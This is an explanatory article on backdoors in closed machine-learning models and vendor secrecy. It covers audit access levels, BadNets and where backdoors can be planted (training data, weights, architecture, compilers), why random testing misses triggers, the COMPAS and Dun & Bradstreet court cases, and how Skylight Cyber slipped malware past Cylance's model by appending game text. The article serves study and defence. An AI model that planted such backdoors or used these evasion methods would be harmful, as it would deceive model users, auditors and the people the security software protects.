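# Backdoors in proprietary black-box models and why vendors conceal model internals

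## Closed models, backdoors and levels of access

Many organisations rely on machine-learning models that they did not train but buy or rent from a vendor, the party that trains or supplies the model. Many vendors keep their models closed, so customers can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the model itself, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Other vendors supply open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, though they may still withhold the training data and methods. In both cases, a dishonest trainer, or an intruder who gains access to the model on its way to the customer, can plant a backdoor, a mechanism that makes the model behave as the planter chooses on certain inputs and normally on the rest.

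### What a vendor can hide, and what nobody can read

A machine-learning system consists of an algorithm, which is a procedure for finding patterns in examples; the training data, which are those examples; and the resulting model, which is the part people use. Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI’s Black Box* gives the example of an algorithm that uses dog photographs to produce a model that spots dogs. A vendor can hide any of the three parts. Hiding the algorithm often achieves little because it is already public, so developers who want to protect their intellectual property tend to hide the model instead, and some hide the training data.

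Secrecy is only one reason why outsiders cannot tell how a model works. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks': Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* distinguishes three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and an opacity that comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. A court order can end the secrecy and a hired expert can make up for the illiteracy, but neither removes the third kind. The weights of a large network are millions or billions of numbers, none of them labelled with a purpose. Someone who has them all can compute the output for any input and still be unable to explain it, or to predict what the model will do on an input nobody has tried. Researchers therefore use "black box" even for systems whose algorithm, data and model are all public.

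### Levels of access

Auditors, customers and regulators have different levels of access to a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies these levels by what each lets an examiner do, and the table follows that scheme.

| Access | What the examiner can do | Tests this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Send inputs and read outputs | Test sets, hand-made attacks, search by trial and error |
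| Queries with scores (one form of grey-box) | Also read the probabilities behind each output | Search guided by small changes in the probabilities |
| Weights (white-box) | Read the weights and internal activity, compute gradients, train the model further | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms, further training to expose dormant behaviour |
| Training data and records (outside-the-box) | Read data, source code, documentation and internal test results | Checks on the data and on the developer's methods |

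A tester can learn more from a model's scores than from its bare outputs. A loan model that returns only "refused" gives the same answer whether an applicant missed the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin. If it also reports a probability, a tester can change one field at a time and keep the changes that move the probability in the desired direction. With access to the weights, the tester can also calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the probability, all in one calculation.

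White-box access and access to records can occur separately. An open-weight model comes with white-box access but possibly no information about its data, while a regulator might read a company's training records without holding the weights. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through a controlled interface but cannot copy its parameters. Under this arrangement, a vendor's fear of losing the weights is no reason to refuse an inspection of them.

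Authors define white-box and grey-box access differently. Casper and colleagues class further training of the model as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes a way to investigate AI systems after something has gone wrong. Its grey-box investigator is typically a company that deploys someone else's model and has its own logs and prompts but not the weights, and its white-box access includes the training data. A claim that an auditor had "grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the auditor could do.

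Third-party evaluators currently tend to get only black-box access, the most limited level, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as the minimum that any audit needs, because they give concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves, whatever its inner workings. That defence holds only for behaviour that appears when someone tests for it, and a backdoor is designed to stay hidden during testing.

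### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behavior that somebody deliberately plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds in its glossary entry for "trojan", a synonym for backdoor, that the trigger must be rare in normal operation. Otherwise it would harm the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

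An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model errs. It exploits a weak spot the model already has, so nobody needs to plant one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, list several differences between these natural weak spots and the backdoors they construct with tools from cryptography. A malicious trainer can plant a backdoor even where honest training would have produced a model with no adversarial examples. Anyone may find and exploit a natural weak spot, but activating the backdoor requires a secret key that the planter keeps. The backdoor also requires a much smaller change to the input. For an input made of d numbers, a natural adversarial example needs a change of roughly √d, while the planted one needs about d^ε for some small ε. If d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these changes are 100 and about 2.5, ignoring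 constants. Not every backdoor has these properties. For example, if the trigger is a sticker, anyone who sees it can copy it.

The same glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a system's own user writes prompts to get around restrictions, such as the model's refusal to answer certain requests. The user does not change the model's training or weights.

Ordinary bugs are harder to separate from backdoors, because the two differ in intention and may produce the same behaviour. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) met this problem repeatedly in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started this programme on detecting backdoors in 2020. Models pick up shortcuts from their data, such as always associating cows with grass, and an attacker can sometimes use such a shortcut just like a planted trigger.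 The report calls these "natural trojans". Finding a trigger that works is therefore evidence of a weakness, but showing that someone planted it requires further evidence.

### BadNets

The first widely known demonstration, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), came from New York University. It describes a customer who specifies a network's design, sends it to a contractor for training and accepts the result if its accuracy on a private test set reaches some threshold. The contractor wants to return a network that passes this test but whose output differs from an honest network's on every input that carries the trigger. Because the contractor may not alter the design, it must achieve both aims through the weights alone.

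Their main experiment used a system that locates and classifies road signs in photographs. It was trained on 8,612 images of American signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They pasted a trigger onto copies of training images, labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the original and altered images together.

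| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on clean images | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stop signs with trigger classified as speed limit | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used only one sign, so the figures in the table are stronger evidence.

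A customer who checked only the averages would accept all three networks. The network with the bomb trigger (second row) lost 12 points on ordinary speed-limit signs, which a customer could have noticed by comparing it with an honestly trained network. But a customer who outsources the training usually has no such network. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, there was no comparable drop to notice, as the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points across 90 variants of the attack.

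The backdoor also persisted when the network was retrained for a different task. Gu and colleagues took a network trained on American traffic signs, with a backdoor that made it misread signs at random. They kept the layers that extract visual features and retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than one derived from a network without the backdoor, and 61.6% when the trigger was present. When they amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger by a factor of twenty, accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean images and 45.1% with the trigger.

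Even in 2017 an attacker had ways to deliver such a network. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained models. It linked to 22 pages that gave no checksum for verifying the download. One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, probably because of an innocent update, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

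### Where someone can plant one

BadNets worked through poisoned training data, but later researchers found ways to insert backdoors at nearly every stage between the data and the running product. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) maps many of them.

- Training data: the planter adds examples that pair the trigger with the desired output, and needs no other access.
- Training procedure: attackers have planted backdoors by reordering clean data and by altering the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some simple kinds of network it is enough to tamper with the random numbers that training starts from, so a trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model.
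- Weights: someone with a finished model can edit its numbers by hand. In one variant the backdoor lies dormant until the customer rounds the weights to save memory, a routine step. As TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* points out, ordinary security tools look for flaws in a program's instructions and have little to find in millions of parameters.
- Architecture: the planter builds the trigger's pathway into the design of the network.
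- The code that compiles, loads and runs the model: a malicious compiler, the program that translates a model into machine code, can insert a backdoor that was never in the data or the weights. Attackers have also changed a model's parameters while it was running.
- The hosting service: whoever runs a rented model can replace it or put filters in front of it and behind it. Customers with query access see only the combined result, and Casper and colleagues note that they cannot examine the filters separately from the model.

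Which remedies work depends on where the backdoor was planted. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2022) tested three backdoored image classifiers, one made with the BadNets method, one with hand-edited weights and one with a backdoor in its architecture. Acting as the defender, they erased all the weights and trained each network from scratch to recognise faces. This removed the first two backdoors, but the third still worked, and the network identified every face as Will Smith when the trigger was present. The BadNets backdoor had survived the Swedish retraining because that left the early layers unchanged, whereas here every layer was erased. Erasing all the weights also discards most of what the customer paid for, since the customer must then train the model.

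### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

An accuracy test measures how often a model is right on a sample of ordinary inputs. If no input in the sample contains the trigger, the backdoor has no effect on the score, and a larger sample of the same kind does not help. A tester might try random inputs instead, hoping to hit the trigger.

Suppose that the trigger is one exact pattern of 32 bits at a fixed place in the input, and that the tester fills that place with fresh random bits each time. There are 2³² = 4,294,967,296 possible patterns, so a single test hits the right one with probability

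p = 1 / 2³² ≈ 2.33 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The chance of at least one hit in N independent tests is one minus the chance of missing every time:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ N × p when N × p is small.

For a million tests, P ≈ 1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00023, or about 0.02%. The tester would need almost three billion tests for a 50% chance of a hit. Even then, the tester would have to recognise that the output is wrong, which is difficult for a loan decision on a made-up applicant.

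A tester who knew where a 32-bit pattern sat could try every possibility in about 50 days at a thousand queries a second. But whoever plants a backdoor can easily choose a trigger with too many possible patterns for such a search. Clifford and colleagues' image trigger has 300 bits, which means about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Their text trigger has only 22 bits, so a million random guesses at the pattern would succeed about a fifth of the time. However, it appears nowhere in Wikipedia, so a tester who used natural text would be very unlikely to find it.

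A tester can find the yellow square without guessing 32 exact bits, because the road-sign network responded to it at many sizes and angles, so a great many images would trigger the backdoor. But the tester still has to think of putting stickers on stop signs, and trying random pixels won't lead them to that idea.

The obvious alternative is to inspect the model directly, which the TrojAI teams spent years doing. Some looked for statistical oddities in the weights, a quick method that works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. Others worked backwards from the model to reconstruct a trigger, which took much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Reese and colleagues report that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, and that traditional detection methods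 fail on large language models, whose triggers can be as subtle as a topic of conversation.

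## Secret scores in court: COMPAS and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Companies sell scoring models to courts, lenders and phone operators, and the people being scored usually learn the result but not how the company calculated it. Two of them, one in Wisconsin and one in Vienna, challenged this in court. Neither suspected a backdoor, but both faced the same problem as anyone who relies on a closed model, which is that outsiders cannot easily check the vendor's claims about it.

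### A prison sentence and a secret score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe (now trading as equivant), estimates whether a defendant will offend again. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes how defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, such as how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

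Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

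Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Defendants have a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he argued that he could not check the accuracy of his score because Northpointe kept the formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group of people rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. His expert witness testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

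The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld the sentence. In earlier cases, courts had found it unlawful to sentence people based on reports they had no chance to see and dispute. The justices thought Loomis was in a better position because he had the same report as the judge, which listed 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, such as 12 previous arrests. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts showed the score to be mistaken. But he could not see how COMPAS weighed the answers and turned them into a score, and the court did not require Northpointe to reveal this to anyone.

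The court did restrict what judges may do with the score. They may consider it when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether supervision in the community would be safe, and what conditions to attach. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must carry these warnings:

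- Northpointe has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools also need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
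- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads the first warning learns that the formula is secret, but not how much less to trust the score as a result. The justices also struggled to evaluate the score without knowing the formula. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each defendant with others of the same sex, and nobody in court could determine who was right. The court approved the use of sex anyway, reasoning that men reoffend more often on average and that a tool that ignored this would misjudge both sexes. Justice Shirley Abrahamson's colleagues refused to let Northpointe file a brief about how COMPAS works, though she wrote in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked both sides to explain it and received few answers.

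The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court never had to rule on a sentence that depended on the secret score. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* describes the ruling as a unanimous decision that the state can continue to use COMPAS to aid judges in sentencing, and quotes the condition that judges observe the court's limits and cautions.

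### Was the formula worth protecting?

A secret formula has little value if a rival can get equally good predictions from public information. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model with four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* summarises a better-known comparison by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from a public COMPAS dataset. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also reported that a linear classifier using only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. This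 result matters more for the question of secrecy, because anyone with access to court records could build such a classifier.

*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) cites further studies in which simple models using age and counts of past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as black-box machine learning. The studies covered several datasets, including one from Broward County, Florida. Some of the simple models are short lists of if-then rules that a judge could memorise and apply without a calculator.

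None of these models is very accurate, since a tool that is right 65% of the time is wrong for about one defendant in three. Two models with the same overall accuracy can also disagree about many individuals. So Northpointe's formula may still contain something of its own, but the simple models show that courts could get predictions of similar quality without relying on a secret formula.

Northpointe had evidence that COMPAS works. Its own researchers judged the predictions satisfactory in one study, and New York State's criminal justice agency reported 71% accuracy for the scale that predicts reoffending. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study found that the general score met the conventional standard but the violence score did not. Even the favourable studies do not show that COMPAS outperforms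 a public alternative. Rudin and colleagues note that when Northpointe published a rebuttal to accusations of racial bias, it gave no reason why the justice system benefits from a complicated or proprietary model.

### Errors that secrecy hides

The Wisconsin court relied on defendants to correct wrong answers on their forms. Glenn Rodríguez noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after a parole board had turned him down, and he tried to correct it. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because, without the formula, he could not show that the error had affected his score.

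Errors of this kind are probably common, because people type the answers in by hand. Rudin and colleagues suggest that even a 1% error rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost every form. That is an overstatement. If errors are independent, the chance that a form with n entries contains at least one is

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 75% for 137 entries. The figure of 137 also exaggerates how much goes into a score. In the breakdown that Rudin and colleagues give of the two recidivism scores, only 40 questionnaire items feed into them, along with two ages. For 40 entries the chance is about 33%, and for a model with two inputs it is 2%. A short model therefore gives typists fewer chances to go wrong, even before anyone considers whether it is public.

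Publishing the formula does not prevent data-entry errors, but it lets anyone with the person's record recalculate the score and find them. In California, someone entered a defendant's criminal history wrongly into a simple, open scoring system, and the defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander. In the Broward County data, Rudin and colleagues found a man with a record of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery who had the lowest possible COMPAS score. They suspected that someone had entered his record wrongly or left it out, but could not confirm it.

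They also found signs that Northpointe's own description of COMPAS was wrong. According to the company's documentation, the raw violence score is a weighted sum, with secret weights w₁ to w₅:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

For people whose current arrest is their first and who have the lowest possible value on the last three items, age equals age at first arrest, so the only part of the score that varies is −(w₁ + w₂) × age. If the documentation is right, their scores should fall on a straight line when plotted against age. In Broward County they did not. The team estimated that ageing from 20 to 30 lowers the raw score by about 0.93, but ageing from 40 to 50 lowers it by only 0.37. This estimate, which only Northpointe could verify, is based on 92 people and assumes that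 they had the lowest values on items the team could not see.

The best-known criticism of COMPAS came from the news organisation ProPublica. It reported in 2016 that black defendants in Broward County were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as high risk, and that race was associated with higher scores after adjusting for age and criminal history. That adjustment assumed a straight-line effect of age. Because black defendants in the data tended to be younger, an error in the age adjustment could look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own curved estimate of the age effect from the general score and tested how well other facts predicted the remainder. Adding race to their best model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account,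 though they could not explain much of the remaining score either. Secrecy therefore hurt the vendor too, since nobody outside the company could settle an accusation that may have been mistaken.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had used an automated process to judge that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The company replied that, because of trade secrecy, it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

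Dun & Bradstreet Austria's explanation was of little use to CK. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, even though the actual assessment had led the operator to turn her down. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it considered the explanation adequate.

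CK challenged that refusal, and the Viennese court hearing her case asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to produce other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify this information.

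In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can demand an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them is based solely on automated processing. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result, and it must be clear enough for them to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement, because most people could not follow either. But a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its model is too complicated to explain.

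The court suggested that a company might adequately explain a result by telling the person how far different data would have changed it. To take an invented example, the company might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could then check whether the one year was correct, or argue that it was a bad reason to refuse her a phone. The court added that if the company's real assessment differed from the one it had described to her, the company would have to explain the difference.

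The court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with this requirement, because the interests must be weighed case by case. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the judges accepted a score whose weights no one outside Northpointe had examined. Under the European procedure, an official can at least compare what the company tells the person with what the model does.

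### Trade secrecy and gaming

Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known in its field, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The case for protecting a scoring model as a trade secret is that it can be expensive to develop and almost free to copy. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that COMPAS came out of years of sociological research, and a competitor with the weights could sell the same scores without paying for that work. A court that orders the formula published cannot later make it secret again.

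Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) argue in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that the simplicity that makes a model easier to explain than a black box also makes it easier to steal. If companies cannot protect simple models, they may stay with black boxes and give applicants explanations that do not match how the model actually produced its decision, in which case a strict disclosure rule would leave applicants knowing less.

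Rudin and colleagues argue that society does not need secrecy to encourage innovation in criminal justice, because academics are willing to build good models for important public purposes at no cost to the courts. This argument is weaker for credit because lenders' repayment records are not public, while court records often are. Outside researchers would therefore find it harder to build an equally good credit model.

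The other standard reason for secrecy is to prevent gaming, which means changing one's inputs to get a result one does not deserve. Many scores rely on proxies, which are facts that correlate with the outcome without causing it. Suppose that 80 of 100 loan applicants would repay, and that 70 of them have a landline telephone, but only 4 of the 20 who would default do. A lender who approves everyone with a landline makes 74 loans, of which 4 (about 5%) go bad. If the lender publishes the rule and 12 of the other 16 who would default install a landline, it makes 86 loans, of which 16 (about 19%) go bad. The lender will then raise its prices or look for a more intrusive test, and honest applicants will bear the burden. The 12 have also spent money on telephones they did not want.

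This works only if people can change the input cheaply without changing what it stands for. Defendants cannot alter their age or their number of previous arrests, so publishing the weights on those would not help them to game COMPAS. They can lie about how many of their friends take drugs, and for such questions the argument for secrecy is much stronger. Nor is every response to a published rule gaming. Someone who pays off a debt because the score counts it has become a better risk, which is what the lender wanted. (Makers of antivirus software face skilled attackers who can test many altered versions of a program, which is a harder problem than an applicant with one form to fill in.)

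### When secrecy serves the vendor

Both arguments assume that the company has a good reason to keep its model secret, but a company with a biased or carelessly built model also has a reason to keep it secret and would give the same explanation. In 2026 two law professors analysed this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has its own interests. They treat those who build and use scoring systems, including private companies, as agents of the public to varying degrees. On this view, the public supervises them through disclosure, so they should not decide for themselves how much to disclose.

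The proposed test starts from a model's errors. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, most of the harm falls on that person. A lender that considers only its own losses will accept many wrongful refusals to avoid a few defaults. An outsider can see this pattern in the error rates without knowing the formula. Under the test, a strong imbalance between types of error, or a strong disparity between social groups, creates a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company has the burden of rebutting.

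COMPAS shows why a company must be able to rebut an inference of wrongdoing drawn from a disparity between groups. ProPublica's error rates would count as such a disparity. But Rudin and colleagues found that a model based on age alone was just as unfair by ProPublica's measure, so the disparity does not establish that Northpointe did anything improper. It is a good reason to examine the formula, which might show that the company did nothing wrong. A practical weakness of the test is that someone has to know the errors first. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the company usually holds whatever outcome data exist.

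Under this proposal, a company might release information in stages, release only part of it, show it to an intermediary, or give regulators more than it gives the public. The European court's procedure for trade secrets fits this scheme, since an authority sees material that the applicant may not. According to the proposal, even where fears of gaming or copying are genuine, companies can ordinarily disclose the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices without much danger. This seems right for copying, because a description of the data does not give a rival the data. It is less certain for gaming, because a single design choice, such as the use of landlines, can be all an applicant needs to know.

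### Explaining a decision without revealing the model

Zhong and colleagues propose a technical compromise called Faithful Defense, which gives each refused applicant a true reason while revealing as little of the model as possible. It works on models made up of rules. Each rule is a list of conditions, and the model refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule.

Suppose one rule in a model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, including a 19-year-old applicant. The obvious explanation, "income below $5,000", reveals the result for every applicant with such an income. Faithful Defense might instead give the explanation "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". This is accurate, because it describes the applicant and the model refuses everyone who fits it, but it tells a competitor nothing about applicants over 20 with incomes below $5,000.

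The algorithm starts from the rule that the applicant met and adds a limited number of further conditions, all true of the applicant, so that the complete description fits as few people in the training data as possible. Finding the best set of conditions can be slow, so one version adds them one at a time, always taking the one that excludes the most remaining people. This version usually took less than a tenth of a second. If an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the system reuses it and reveals nothing new.

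Zhong and colleagues tested Faithful Defense on three credit datasets. Simulated attackers made 2,000 queries and used the answers and explanations to train copies of the model. On two of the datasets, the copies usually made more mistakes with Faithful Defense than when the system disclosed the rule itself or padded it with random conditions. In some cases they did about as badly as copies trained without explanations. The advantage was less clear on the third dataset. The team also compared Faithful Defense with LIME, a popular method that explains a black box by approximating it near a single case. Depending on the dataset, between 3% and 20% of the people whom the model did not refuse still matched LIME's explanations for a refusal, but none matched those from Faithful Defense.

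However, the added conditions can mislead the 19-year-old, who might reasonably conclude that the refusal will no longer apply at 21, when only a higher income would help. Zhong and colleagues would attach a notice that other reasons may exist, and they point out that the lender could have split its rule into one for people up to 20 and one for people over 20 without changing any decisions. That makes the explanation logically correct, but it does not correct the applicant's false impression. The European court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, and an explanation with irrelevant conditions does this badly. A lender could add a true statement of what would have changed the outcome, but that would reveal some of what the added conditions were meant to hide.

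The protection is also temporary. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough queries can copy a model from its answers alone, so careful explanations can at most avoid making the theft much faster.

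## A hidden weakness in a secret antivirus model: Cylance

Antivirus makers have a better argument for secrecy than most vendors, because attackers look for ways around each new version. Cylance, which BlackBerry bought in 2019 for $1.4 billion, sold an antivirus product called CylancePROTECT that relied mainly on a machine-learning model. The company encrypted the model and obfuscated the code around it, making the code hard to understand without changing what it did. In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, showed that they could make the product accept almost any malicious program by adding text from a video game to it.

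### From 7,000 features to one score

Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, pieces of code or data known from earlier malware, so the vendor has to keep sending out new ones. Cylance advertised its model as able to recognise previously unseen malware too, and retrained it only about every six months. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) mentions a Cylance-funded test in which a 2015 version detected malware that first appeared in 2016 and 2018.

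The researchers' own account, Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), explains how the model scored a file. The software first collected the file's properties, such as how many sections it had and whether its checksum was correct, and compared them with values stored in the model. For example, it looked up the file's date stamp in a list of 3,523 date ranges. Each comparison raised or lowered some of the entries in a list of 7,000 numbers, called features. Three tables of weights (A, B and C) then reduced the features x to 256 numbers, then to another 256, and finally to one. Leaving out some rescaling, the calculation was

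score = f(C · f(B · f(A · x))),

where f is a curve that flattens out for large values. The three tables contain 7,000 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 weights, or about 1.86 million. The product's log files showed the result on a scale from −1000 for the most malicious files to 1000 for the most harmless.

Encryption did little to keep the researchers out. The product scored files on the customer's own computer, so it had to decrypt the model there, and anyone who bought it received everything needed to do the same. The researchers could even use Cylance's own code to score any file they liked without decrypting the model themselves. More elaborate protection can also fail. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that several published schemes for hiding a language model's weights on customers' devices share a weakness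 that lets an attacker extract a close copy.

### The exception list

After the model scored a file, a second mechanism could overrule the result. It contained a few dozen exceptions, each representing a family of programs to accept or block regardless of the model's score. The software compared the file's features with those stored for each exception and applied the exception if they were close enough. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added this list in a hurry to correct the model's mistakes.

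The researchers first considered disguising malware as one of the programs on Cylance's exception list. This seemed impractical because the malware would have to match the program on thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. But each exception had a name, and one was named after a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had retrained the main model after adding this exception, and that the model had learned to treat text from the game as strong evidence that a file was harmless. They bought the game, tested its text, and found that it had this effect. The exception list had led them to the bias, but the bias itself was in the main model.

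Text is an easy feature to manipulate because programs contain a lot of it, such as menu labels and error messages, and adding text that a program never uses doesn't change what the program does. Suppose a much simpler model than Cylance's subtracts 1 from a file's score for each suspicious feature and adds 0.05 for each recognised piece of game text. A malicious file with 20 suspicious features starts at −20. Adding 1,000 pieces of game text raises its score to −20 + 50 = 30, and the model accepts it even though all 20 suspicious features are still there.

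### How often it worked

The researchers began with a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, and the added text raised its score from −852 to 999. According to Vice, the score of WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals around the world in 2017, rose from −1000 to 545. The method worked on all ten of the most common malware samples of May 2019. Of 384 other malicious files, about 84% passed as harmless at first, and 88.54% (340 files) passed when the researchers added the text several times. They also ran modified malware on virtual machines protected by Cylance to see whether another part of the product would stop it, but nothing did.

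Skylight Cyber called this a universal bypass. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) at first confirmed that the problem could be used to bypass the product's anti-malware component. In its statement of 21 July 2019, the company denied that the bypass was universal and said that it affected only one of several anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US-government-sponsored body that publishes warnings about software flaws, gave two success rates for the bypass in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The researchers succeeded about 85% of the time, while Cylance reported 50% from its internal tests. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

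Cylance had a point about the word "universal", since the product still caught 44 of the 384 files even after the researchers repeated the text. But attackers can buy the product and test their files before using them, so they need only one that works. If each file has a 50% chance of getting through and the results are independent, an attacker with five different malicious programs has a 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% chance of getting at least one through. The virtual-machine tests also count against the claim that other components limited the damage. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the product also used signatures and fixed rules, but that the machine-learning model took precedence.

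Cylance released a fix within days. The fix added checks for tampering with features, changed the model to detect when certain features had disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected this to stop the specific text the researchers had used from working and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave attackers enough freedom to fool the model, because researchers had fooled similar networks in areas such as face recognition. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

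At the company's request, the testing firm SE Labs then altered a range of malware using the researchers' technique and others. The updated CylancePROTECT detected every variation, according to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). But on 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the original bypass still worked on the home edition, a separate product called Cylance SmartAV. Both results can be true because SE Labs tested the business edition, which the researchers had not been able to check.

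### An accident that worked like a backdoor

The available evidence suggests that the weakness was an accident, and nobody showed that it had been planted. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight Cyber's chief executive and one of the two researchers, told Vice that the model favoured games because Cylance had been getting false alarms about them. Permeh said it was entirely possible that, in learning what good files look like, the company had "overestimated the goodness" of their attributes. If these accounts are right, Cylance fixed embarrassing false alarms with a shortcut and did not check what else it had changed.

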